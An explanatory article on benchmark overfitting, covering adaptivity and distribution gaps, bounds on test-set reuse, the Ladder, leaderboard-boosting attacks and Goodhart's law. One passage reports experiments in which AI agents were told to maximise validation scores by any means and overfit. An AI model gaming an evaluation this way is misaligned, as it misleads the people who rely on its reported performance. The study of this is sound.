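# Benchmark overfitting: diminishing returns and decoupling

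## What a benchmark score measures and the two ways it can mislead

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a competition in which the data is split into a training set and a test set, model builders may do anything with the training set, and the models are ranked on the test set. Benchmark overfitting occurs when this competition raises scores more than it raises performance on new data of the same kind. In the milder form, diminishing returns, the models still improve, but by less than their scores suggest. In the more serious form, decoupling, scores keep rising while performance on new data stays flat or gets worse.

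Suppose an email provider wants a program that recognises spam, and has 10,000 messages that people have labelled. It puts 8,000 of them into a training set, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the program classifies most of those messages correctly. The engineers use another 1,000 messages, the validation set, to compare versions of the program. The last 1,000 are the test set, which the engineers use only once, after choosing a version, to get the score they report. If that version classifies 920 of the 1,000 correctly, its test score is 92%.

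The provider wants to know the program's population performance, which is its expected performance on all data from the source of the test set (here, all the mail its users receive, not just those 1,000 messages). Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write this as V(A) = E[s(A, W)], where s(A, W) is the score between 0 and 1 that system A gets on a task W drawn at random from the source, and E is the average over all the tasks that the source could have produced. Nobody can compute that average directly, so the provider uses the test score to estimate it. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explains that test error is an unbiased estimate if the test items come from the source of interest, meaning that it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. With 1,000 messages and a score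 near 92%, chance moves the result by less than about 1.7 points in either direction 19 times out of 20.

The estimate becomes biased once people use the test set to choose the model. Another set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes therefore tells students not to use the test set for any choice about a model, and not to evaluate many alternatives on it. Research fields nevertheless publish leaderboards, tables that rank models by test score, and researchers look at the table, change their models and try again. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes even tuning hyperparameters on the test set as common practice. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the size of each training step, that people choose before training begins. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that reported results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. That count excludes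 the trial runs behind each paper.

### The selection loop and the training loop

Two different processes push a model's numbers up, and either can overfit.

In the selection loop, researchers keep, change or discard models according to their test scores. They optimise the test score as a proxy for population performance.

In the training loop, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on a fixed set of training examples. This training error is a proxy for the error the model would make on all data from the same source. Textbooks usually use "overfitting" to describe a problem in this loop. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* defines it as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. *Deep Learning with Python* gives three beginner's examples: sorting film reviews, sorting texts by topic and predicting house prices. In all three, performance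 on the training data kept improving, but after just a few epochs (complete passes through the training data), performance on unseen data began to diverge from it.

In practice, the training loop sits inside the selection loop. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) built a small version of this setup with an AI agent as the researcher. The agent edits a training script and trains a model on the training set (the training loop), then requests the model's score on a validation set and decides what to try next (the selection loop). The validation set plays the role of a field's public test set. The experimenters also keep a holdout set that the agent never sees, and use it afterwards to estimate how much lower the best model's validation error is than its population error.

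The training loop reveals far more about the data than the selection loop does. A training algorithm works through every example together with its answer, often many times, and may adjust millions of weights to fit them. A researcher in the selection loop usually gets one score per attempt. Bertran and colleagues also deliberately removed this limit. They gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means, which more or less turned the agents' selection loop into a training loop. At 38 of 102 checkpoints (moments when an agent had set a new best), the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

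Ordinary research can drift the same way, though much more slowly. Arora and Zhang's *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) repeats a warning from Dwork and colleagues (2015) that researchers who build on one another's models, copying hyperparameters and even code, are implicitly training on the test set. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it leaves open how large the effect is, since copied settings carry far less information about the test set than the test items would.

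### Diminishing returns and decoupling

Each model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the optimised number on the horizontal axis and population performance on the vertical axis. The slope of the line through the points is the real improvement per point gained on the optimised number. A slope of one means all the gain is real. Diminishing returns means the slope is positive but either shrinking or below one, and decoupling means it is zero or less. These definitions apply to both loops, with the test score on the horizontal axis for the selection loop and accuracy on the training data for the training loop.

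Here are invented scores, in per cent, for three successive leaders in two fields. The fresh-data scores come from a test set whose items were not used to build, train or choose the models.

| | First leader | Second leader | Third leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard score, both fields | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Fresh-data score, field A | 75 | 82 | 84.5 |
| Fresh-data score, field B | 75 | 76 | 73 |

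In field A, the first ten points gained on the leaderboard come with a gain of seven points on fresh data, a slope of 0.7. The next five come with a gain of 2.5, a slope of 0.5. Returns are diminishing, but the top model on the leaderboard is still the best on fresh data. In field B, the first ten points come with a gain of only one point on fresh data, a slope of 0.1. Over the next five, the score on fresh data falls by three points, a slope of −0.6. Field B has decoupled, and the top model on its leaderboard is the worst of the three on fresh data.

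It helps to rewrite the slope in terms of the gap between the leaderboard score and the fresh-data score:

slope = 1 − (growth of the gap ÷ growth of the leaderboard score)

Under diminishing returns with a slope below one, the gap therefore grows, but by less than a point for every point gained. Decoupling begins once the gap grows at least as fast as the score. The gap widens in both fields, from 5 to 8 to 10.5 points in field A and from 5 to 14 to 22 in field B. To tell which form a field is in, one has to compare the growth of the gap with the growth of the score, because models can do worse on new data, and by a growing margin, in either form.

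Decoupling in a field has to be a claim about the trend over many models, so one false improvement is not enough to show it either. Sun and colleagues studied programs that improve themselves by proposing changes, testing them on a fixed benchmark and keeping the winners. They call it a false promotion when a program adopts a change that brings no improvement on the population the benchmark samples, which amounts to decoupling over a single step. In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one evaluation set, and they used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check which improvements were real. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of promotions were false. The researchers' own method limits the proposer's feedback to which change won, if any, and requires stronger evidence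 as the search goes on. It cut the false share to zero, but its final program finished within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing method's, so any false promotions under that competitor had not kept it from performing about as well.

The trend can in principle turn downward, and according to the strong version of Goodhart's law, it will if people optimise an imperfect measure hard enough.

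### What a drop in score is made of

The scores in the table hide a difficulty: a fresh test set never comes from exactly the same source as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, faced this when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Write L for the error rate, S for the old test set, D for the source it came from, S′ for the new test set and D′ for the new source. They split the difference between old and new test error into three parts:

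L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the difference between a model's test error and its population error caused by using that test to choose models. Luck alone can produce this gap. Suppose twenty spam filters all have a population performance of 92%, and each is tested on the same 1,000 messages. If their chance errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 93.6% on average, and its maker would report a 1.6-point improvement that was due to chance. Reusing the test set widens the gap, because researchers then build the next twenty filters on the lucky one. Sun and colleagues separate the effects of selection and repeated testing from the effect of reuse. Picking the best of several candidates, and testing over many rounds, would produce some false winners even with new evaluation data every time. Reuse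 adds a further problem because later candidates are fitted to the results of earlier tests on the same items.

The second bracket is the distribution gap, which arises because the new source differs a little from the old one and is often harder. The people who chose the images may have been stricter, or the photographs may come from different years. The gap is not due to chance, so a larger test set would not shrink it.

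The last bracket is sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of items for the new test set. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap. It is usually the least worrying because we can calculate its likely size. For their new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most two.

The third leader in field A has an error of 5% on the old test set and 15.5% on the new one. Suppose its population error is 8% on the old source and 15% on the new source. Then 3 points of the 10.5-point increase would come from the adaptivity gap, 7 from the distribution gap and 0.5 from sampling error, so most of the increase would not come from overfitting to the test set. But with only the two test scores, nobody could tell this case from one in which the adaptivity gap was 7 points and the distribution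 gap was 3.

Recht and colleagues get around this by comparing many models from successive years. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they would be expected to have a larger adaptivity gap. The researchers describe an extreme case of decoupling in the selection loop, in which population accuracy levels off or even falls from one model to the next while test accuracy keeps rising. They did not find this on the two image benchmarks, where later models gained even more on the new test sets than on the old ones. The comparison works best if the distribution gap is about the same for every model, because it then lowers all the new scores equally and doesn't change the slope of new scores against old ones. If the harder items lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, the distribution gap can also steepen the slope and hide some overfitting.

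The decomposition also helps clarify the word "overfitting", which people use for different things. Benjamin Recht distinguishes three kinds. Statistical overfitting is the error from measuring on a limited sample. Adaptive overfitting occurs when people have consulted the test set so much that the model does poorly on a new sample from the same source. Contextual overfitting occurs when the new data differs in some way from the data used to build the model. The three correspond roughly to sampling error, the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap, and only adaptive overfitting results from competing on a benchmark.

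Other work divides the subject differently. *What is overfitting?* (2021) lists adaptive, benign, tempered, catastrophic and sequential overfitting as recent examples from the literature, and says it is often unclear which basic concept they refer to. The concept people agree on most readily compares training error with test error, or with the lowest error any model could reach. By that standard, a model can be badly overfitted and still be the best one available, because a large difference between training and test error does not show that further training made the test error worse.

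### Wrong level, wrong order

A benchmark score can misstate how good a model is, or it can put two models in the wrong order. Sanmi Koyejo writes in the essay *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass". In field A, the latest leader's score is wrong by 10.5 points, but the three models are ranked correctly.

Which of the two errors matters depends on the reader. A team building a model mostly needs to know whether the new version beats the old one, and it can tolerate an inaccurate level. A regulator deciding whether a system is good enough to release needs the level to be accurate. Koyejo adds that a developer who misreads a score typically loses a training cycle, while a system that wrongly passes a test can harm users who had no say in the measurement.

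Under diminishing returns, benchmark scores are inaccurate but still rank the models correctly, at least in expectation. The real differences between models are smaller than the scores suggest. The five-point lead of field A's third model is really a lead of 2.5 points, and on a fresh test set of 1,000 items, where chance can move each score by about two points, the two models could easily swap places. Under decoupling, a negative slope reverses the order, and a slope of zero means the order on the leaderboard is unrelated to how good the models are.

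Inflated scores still rank models correctly if every score is inflated equally. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* suggests that researchers tolerate tuning on the test set because they assume it is reasonable to compare one test-tuned model with another. This assumption is plausible for models with similar settings and similar amounts of tuning, but weaker when one laboratory runs a thousand trials and another runs ten.

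### Saturation and contamination

Two other complaints about benchmarks are often confused with overfitting. One is saturation, which means that scores have bunched so closely near the top that the benchmark no longer separates the best models. Koyejo cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer distinguished between frontier models. A saturated benchmark may still be accurate. If two spam filters score 99.2% and 99.3%, both may really be that good, and the test is too easy to rank them.

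Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The training loop then fits the answers to the test directly, and the score partly measures memory. Contamination has become hard to rule out for language models because they train on huge quantities of internet text. *Position* (2025) argues for evaluating such models through competitions with new tasks, and proposes treating test data as leaked once someone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. Secrecy protects against contamination but does not stop the selection loop. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that repeated use can overfit a benchmark even when the test set is hidden and no model has trained on it, because the scores alone reveal some information about the test set.

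Training on the test task can also distort a ranking. This legitimate practice prepares a model for the kind of question in a benchmark without using the actual items, much as a student works through practice papers. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt compares a worse student who prepared well for an exam with a better student who did not. Finding the better student requires accounting for preparation, which Hardt does by training every model further on the same task-specific data before the test.

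## How far reusing a test set can inflate scores in theory

A limit on the adaptivity gap also limits how much reusing a test set can raise scores without real improvement. Researchers look for such limits in adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens to statistical guarantees when people choose each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Dwork and colleagues started the field in 2015. For the same test set and the same number of models, the possible inflation in the field's results ranges from about 2 points to more than 30, depending on how people choose the models.

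### Models fixed in advance

Suppose researchers finish k models before anyone opens a test set of n items. For any one model, each item is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the model's population error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the average of n tosses is likely to stray from that probability. Write R_S(f) for the error of model f on the test set S, and R_D(f) for its population error. Then

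P(|R_S(f) − R_D(f)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

The chance that at least one of the k models strays by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the k separate chances. This step is known as the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the result as

P(at least one model is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and solving for ε gives

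ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 test items, 1,000 models and δ = 5%, ε is 0.023, so with 95% confidence, all 1,000 test scores are within 2.3 points of the models' population performance. The margin would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly with the number of models because the error is of order √(log k / n), in which k appears only inside a logarithm.

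### Where the proof fails

The argument fails when a researcher looks at the first model's score before building the second. Hoeffding's inequality requires the test items to be a fresh sample for the model being tested. If the maker of a spam filter keeps a rule because it happened to help on these 1,000 messages, the filter depends partly on the messages. Its test errors then don't behave like tosses of a coin whose bias is the population error, so the inequality no longer applies.

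Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, recover a weaker guarantee by counting every model that the researcher might have built. They treat the researcher as a fixed rule that turns any list of past scores into a next model. The first model is the same whatever the test set contains. It can get anywhere from 0 to n examples right, so it has n + 1 possible scores, and each can lead to a different second model. Continuing for k rounds produces a tree with at most (n + 1)^k models. The test set determines the researcher's path through the tree but not the tree itself, so the union bound applies to all the models in it.

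The logarithm now contains (n + 1)^k instead of k, so the error is of order √(k·log(n + 1) / n) and grows with the square root of k. For 10,000 items and 1,000 models, the margin of error guaranteed at 95% confidence rises from 2.3 points to 68, which is almost no guarantee.

### An attack that reaches the worst case

That count might seem far too pessimistic, since it includes vast numbers of models that nobody would build. But Blum and Hardt describe an attack that nearly matches it. It needs no training data and no knowledge of the task. Take a test with two possible answers per item and 10,000 items whose answers are hidden:

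1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each has a population accuracy of exactly 50%, but chance spreads their test scores around that value, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%. There will be about 500 of them, with an average score of about 50.4%.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more than half the time. On a typical item, about 252 of the 500 lists are right, and chance moves that number up or down by about 11. Because this slight lean exists on every item, the majority vote is right on about 57% of them. On new items, the same procedure is a majority vote of coin tosses and gets 50%. The leaderboard score has risen by seven points with no change in population performance, which is a pure case of decoupling.

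The advantage of each kept list shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and voting multiplies it by roughly √k, so the gain is of order √(k/n). For 1,000 submissions (k) and 10,000 items (n), √(k/n) is 0.32, which puts the worst case on the order of 30 points. This figure is only a rough scale, because the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified and the simple version of the attack gains much less. Giving more weight to lists with more extreme scores would raise the final score in this example to about 62%. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) use a weighted vote of this kind in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* and find that it beats the original attack.

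Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack under the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle calculated leaderboard scores on a hidden part of the test items and reported them to five decimal places. In the simulation, the final submission scored much better than chance on the 4,000 items used for the leaderboard, but no better than chance on the 8,000 other items.

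Ordinary researchers do not work like this. They train models on training data, and all 10,000 of a model's answers come from one set of weights, so they cannot choose the answers one by one. They would also throw away a model that scored 50.4% instead of saving it for a vote. The closest normal practice is ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models, and Hardt and Recht note the resemblance. But people usually ensemble a handful of good models, not hundreds of bad ones that beat chance on the test set by luck. Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry out an effective attack by accident.

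### Reporting only clear improvements

Dwork and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the reported scores, so that they reveal less about the test set, reduces the worst-case error from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n. In the running example, that is a drop from 32 points to 6, ignoring constant factors. But under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

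Blum and Hardt avoid that limit by requiring an accurate score only for the best submission so far, rather than for every submission, which is all a leaderboard needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission's test error with the best error published so far. If the new error is lower by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

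The guarantee comes from the same tree with most of the branches removed. Every published improvement lowers the best error by at least one step, and error cannot fall below zero, so a step of 5 points allows only about 20 improvements, however many submissions people make. A list of when those improvements came and the new values is enough to reconstruct everything that participants have learned. There are far fewer possible lists than (n + 1)^k, and the resulting error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

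In the running example, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a 95% guarantee of about 16 points with the best choice of step. This bound is still loose, but it rises to only about 19 points for a million submissions, whereas √(k/n) would be far above 100%. The Ladder did much better than its guarantee in the simulated attack, where its published score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of k random lists. Each lucky record makes the next one harder to reach, so random submissions set only about log k records. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improves the guarantee further by adding noise, which narrows the gap between the Ladder's error and the lowest error possible. The protection weakens if one participant opens many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

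The guarantee is much tighter if the leaderboard reveals even less and improvements are few. Bertran and colleagues gave their research agents one bit of feedback per submission: "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the 95% margin was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

Sun and colleagues count histories in a similar way to decide how much evidence a self-improving program should need before it adopts a change. If the program has adopted five changes in 100 rounds, with eight candidates per round, there are about 2.5 trillion possible histories. Their method divides the allowed chance of error among them. Suppose there are 10,000 test items and the old and new versions give different results on 5% of them. Under their formula, the smallest real improvement the method can reliably detect then grows from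 about 0.8 points in the first round to about 2.2 points after those five changes. Reusing the test set safely therefore means missing small but real improvements late in the search.

Most research leaderboards publish every score, so these guarantees do not cover them directly. Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may still explain why overfitting is often mild. If researchers only check whether a new model is well above the previous best, and ignore the score otherwise, they are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Hardt and Recht add that the pressure to publish record results encourages this. The experiment by Bertran and colleagues offers some support, because agents with one-bit feedback found models as good as those found by agents that saw full scores. This shows that researchers could do without full scores, but not that they ignore the extra information when they have it.

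### Similar models share their luck

The union bound adds up the k models' chances of failure as if no two models could fail together. If two spam filters agree on 990 of 1,000 messages, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one will almost certainly overstate the accuracy of the other, so testing the second filter adds little risk.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 well-known ImageNet models and measured how often the two models in each of the 2,145 pairs were both right or both wrong. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent mistakes. Models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10 were also highly similar.

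They then calculated how many models one could test on 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of its true value. The ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models, and taking the models' similarity into account allows roughly four times as many. Mania and colleagues obtain far larger numbers by adding an assumption about the structure of the models' predictions. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang object that this calculation requires mistakes on hard examples to be independent, which is difficult to verify.

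The fourfold gain applies only to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove an adaptive version, which in a favourable case reduces the error from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n, as much as adding noise would. But it requires all the models in the tree to be similar, including those that researchers would have built if earlier scores had been different. Nobody can measure how similar those unbuilt models would have been, so the 66 real models make the condition plausible at best.

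Similarity between models more certainly helps in ranking them. The uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores depends only on the items where one is right and the other wrong. If that happens on 15% of 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.39 points. If it happened on 38% of them, as it would if the models' mistakes were independent, the standard error would be 0.62 points. A shared test set can therefore measure the difference between two similar models more accurately than it measures either model's score.

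### Many possible answers

The attack on a two-answer test works partly because a wrong guess reveals the right answer. On ImageNet, a wrong guess rules out only one of 1,000 classes. Feldman and colleagues proved that with m classes, an attacker who knows nothing about the answers can gain at most about √(k/(nm)) or k/n, whichever is larger, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the running example, going from two classes to ten lowers this limit from about 30 points to about 10. Adding more classes does not lower it further, because k/n is also 10 points. Feldman and colleagues also describe an attack that reaches k/n, up to the same factors, by working out the exact answers for part of the test set. This attack needs access to the test items and an impractical amount of computation.

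Real developers know a lot about the answers. A standard ImageNet model is right about 75% of the time, and when it is wrong, its second choice is often right. An attacker who considers only the top two choices faces a two-class problem again. Feldman and colleagues therefore recommend treating n as the number of hard items and m as the number of plausible answers for each. The best of their attacks using this knowledge gained about 3 points on ImageNet's 50,000 test images after 5,000 queries. The running example has the same ratio of queries to items, and its two-class worst case is on the order of 30 points. This is good evidence that having many classes makes deliberate attacks harder, but a better attack may exist. The formal bound also assumes a distribution of labels that Arora and Zhang call unnatural.

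### Short descriptions

Arora and Zhang look at the finished model instead of the history that led to it. If someone can describe a model in b bits, it is one of at most 2^b models with descriptions of that length. A union bound over all of them gives an error of order √(b/n), no matter how many models people tried along the way. But a modern network has millions of weights, and a description that listed them all would make the bound useless.

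Their solution is to describe the recipe and let the reader train the network. They imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep since the test set was created, and who knows everything humanity knew then but nothing discovered since. The description length of a model is the smallest number of bits that would let this referee reproduce its result. The weights add no bits, since the referee starts from random ones and trains them. "Train with momentum 0.9" takes few bits, because momentum (a way of smoothing successive training steps) is an old technique. Batch normalization, a later technique that rescales the signals inside a network, needs a full explanation. It may have become popular because it raised scores on test sets like this one.

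Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for two ImageNet models, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. The results depend on how the bits in English text are counted and on whether the referee already knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its makers developed it on the 2010 data, so it may not depend on the 2012 test images. The table gives the most and least favourable cases. An answer counts as an error if the right label is not among the model's top five.

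| | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-264 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 4.49% | 5.29% |
| Shortest description | 426 bits | 362 bits |
| Resulting limit on population error | 7.39% | 8.08% |
| Longest description | 1,032 bits | 980 bits |
| Resulting limit on population error | 9.49% | 10.35% |

By this estimate, reusing the test set inflated the two models' scores by at most 3 to 5 percentage points. That is far below the general worst case, but not negligible for models with a test error of about 5%. A drop in error from 5% to 4% could still have come entirely from overfitting to the test set.

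No such referee exists, so Arora and Zhang had to judge for themselves what the referee would understand, and nobody could check whether their few hundred bits were enough to rebuild ResNet-152. Bertran and colleagues came closer to a real test by using AI agents, which can start with no memory of earlier work. After one agent had searched for a good model, another compressed its strategy into a short prompt, and new agents tried to reproduce the result from only the prompt and the training data. Across eight datasets, prompts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) were largely enough. For one language model, 16 tokens preserved the full performance, but cutting the prompt to 8 caused a sharp drop. When the experimenters had deliberately made agents overfit, the new agents did not reproduce the false gains.

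This supports the idea that good strategies are short, but the numerical guarantee is still loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 10,000 test items, the formula allows an error of about 14 points, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. Strictly, the guarantee also covers only the reproduced model, not the original. And unlike Rip van Winkle, an agent built on a recent language model has probably been trained on years of papers about what scores well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the prompt's length does not account for that knowledge.

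### Leaderboards with several criteria

All these results assume that a benchmark gives each model one score. Many language-model benchmarks report several, such as one each for mathematics, coding and translation, and users can weight them as they like. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Youssef Allouah and John Duchi ask whether the Ladder's protection still holds when a benchmark reports several scores.

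In their setup, a benchmark has d criteria, and each model has an error on every one. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user requests a set of weights for the criteria. The benchmark then returns an estimate of the lowest weighted error among all models so far. Like the Ladder, it only has to estimate the best result so far, but that result now depends on the weights.

The Ladder worked because a single error score can fall by a fixed step only a limited number of times. That limit no longer holds when models are judged on several criteria. Take three models with errors of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. The second beats the first by 0.1 if the criteria count equally, and the third beats both by at least 0.3 if only the second criterion counts. Each model sets a new record under some weighting, which gives developers new information about the test set.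 Allouah and Duchi define a benchmark's frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new one becomes the best by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting. They prove that frontier capacity can grow exponentially with d, the number of criteria.

Their theorem concerns the number of test items that the best possible reporting method needs to keep every answer accurate to a fixed level. If the number of criteria, d, is fixed, the number of items grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions, as with the Ladder. Once d exceeds a constant times log k, it grows in proportion to √k, the same rate as for giving an accurate score to every adaptively chosen model. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Reporting only the name of an approximately best model does not avoid the √k growth. Restricting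 how users can weight the criteria does help. If they can look at only one criterion at a time, the √k growth appears only when d is of order k.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a router, a rule that randomly sent every question to one of two existing models. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker combined the successful routers into a final router by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's total score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one.

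The final router often ranked first on the reused test items, but it never ranked first on the held-out items. On average, it ranked first on the reused items in 48.5% of trials when the attacker saw only record totals, and in 95.2% when it saw the separate criteria. On the HELM Lite benchmark, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. Requiring larger improvements before releasing any feedback produced fewer false winners, but a large enough margin also hides real progress.

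For leaderboards with several criteria, the theorem removes one of the main reasons to expect reuse to be harmless. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements may still learn a lot about the test set if there are many ways to improve. But the attack was deliberate, and the theorem describes a worst case. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

### Which results limit the adaptivity gap

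Counting all possible models gives a limit on score inflation for any benchmark that reports a single score, but the limit is useless once the number of submissions is a sizeable fraction of the number of test items. The Ladder and related methods give a meaningful limit if the organisers actually withhold the scores these methods require them to withhold. Only the description-length argument gives a usable number for well-known models on an ordinary leaderboard, and that number depends on trusting a hypothetical referee.

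The other arguments make a small gap plausible but don't prove it. The measured similarity of models limits errors only for models fixed in advance, the many-classes bound assumes an attacker with no knowledge of the answers, and the idea that researchers behave like the Ladder is a guess about their habits. None of these arguments can be used to predict the size of the gap on a particular benchmark. That requires measurements, such as the comparison by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) of public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions.

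## When optimising an imperfect measure stops helping and when it does harm

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under this version, a school that teaches to a standardised test will eventually stop improving its pupils' education. In a strong version of the law, optimising the measure past some point makes the outcome worse, possibly worse than if nobody had optimised at all. For benchmarks, this would mean decoupling with a negative slope, in which the underlying capability falls as the score rises.

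A small example is fitting a curve to ten data points, where the measure is the error on those points and the goal is to predict values between them. A model with 4 adjustable parameters can't pass through all ten points, so its curve runs smoothly near them. A model with 10,000 parameters passes through every point and is still smooth in between. A model with 10 parameters does worst because only one of its possible curves passes through every point, and that curve swings wildly between them.

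On this account, harm is greatest when a model's capacity roughly matches the task. A weak model can't optimise the measure far enough that it stops tracking the goal, and a very large one can satisfy the measure without doing anything extreme elsewhere. So the strong version tends to hold, but it has exceptions.

### The measure as goal plus discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

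M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy. On a leaderboard, M is the test score, G is population performance, and ξ is whatever separates them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat optimisation as selection: discard every candidate whose M is below a bar, raise the bar, and see what happens to the average G of the survivors.

Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Then the expected goal of a candidate with score m is

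E[G | M = m] = E[G] + Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) × (m − E[M])

Selecting for a high score on the measure M raises both the goal and the discrepancy between M and the goal, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of each point gained on M is a gain in the goal, however high the score.

When spam filters are tested on 1,000 messages, chance moves a score near 92% with a standard deviation of about 0.86 points. If the filters' population performance varies by the same amount, a filter that scores two points above average is probably one point better than average. If the filters are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, only about a ninth of any lead is real. Returns can therefore shrink as a field's leading models converge, even if researchers don't change how they use the test set. But the real fraction of a lead never reaches zero, so the Gaussian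 case produces diminishing returns but never decoupling.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also track the correlation between M and G among the survivors. In the Gaussian case, it falls extremely slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter, because the survivors' scores cluster just above the cutoff and leave little variation in M to correlate with G. If the correlation in the whole pool is 0.99, their rule of thumb suggests that this becomes a problem when about one candidate in 50 billion is selected.

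### Why heavy tails make extreme scores uninformative

The result changes if very large discrepancies are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose half the candidates in a pool are weak (G = 0) and half are good (G = 1). To clear a bar of 6, a weak candidate needs a discrepancy of at least 6 and a good one needs at least 5. The proportion of good candidates among those that clear the bar therefore depends on how much rarer discrepancies of at least 6 are than discrepancies of at least 5.

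The table shows what percentage of the candidates that clear the bar are good, for three kinds of independent discrepancy: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

| Bar | 2 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87 | 94 | 99.7 | over 99.9 |
| Exponential | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Power law | 89 | 77 | 63 | 54 |

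Under the normal distribution, each extra unit of discrepancy is rarer than the last by a growing factor, so raising the bar keeps increasing the share of good candidates. Under the exponential, the factor is constant, and raising the bar leaves that share unchanged. Under the power law, a discrepancy of 20 is almost as common as one of 19. A candidate that clears the bar of 20 almost certainly did so through a huge discrepancy, which good and weak candidates are about equally likely to have. As the bar rises, the share of good candidates therefore goes from 50% with no selection up to 89%, then falls back towards 50%.

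El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the discrepancy between the measure and the goal follows an exponential distribution, they get what they call the weak law, under which further optimisation is useless. For example, if the discrepancy averages 0.1, the expected goal levels off at about 0.9 however strict the selection. When the discrepancy follows a power law, they get the strong law, under which further optimisation is harmful. The measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates, and the expected goal falls back towards the average of the unselected pool. This can start early even when the overall correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.99, they advise against keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates, and they say that safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

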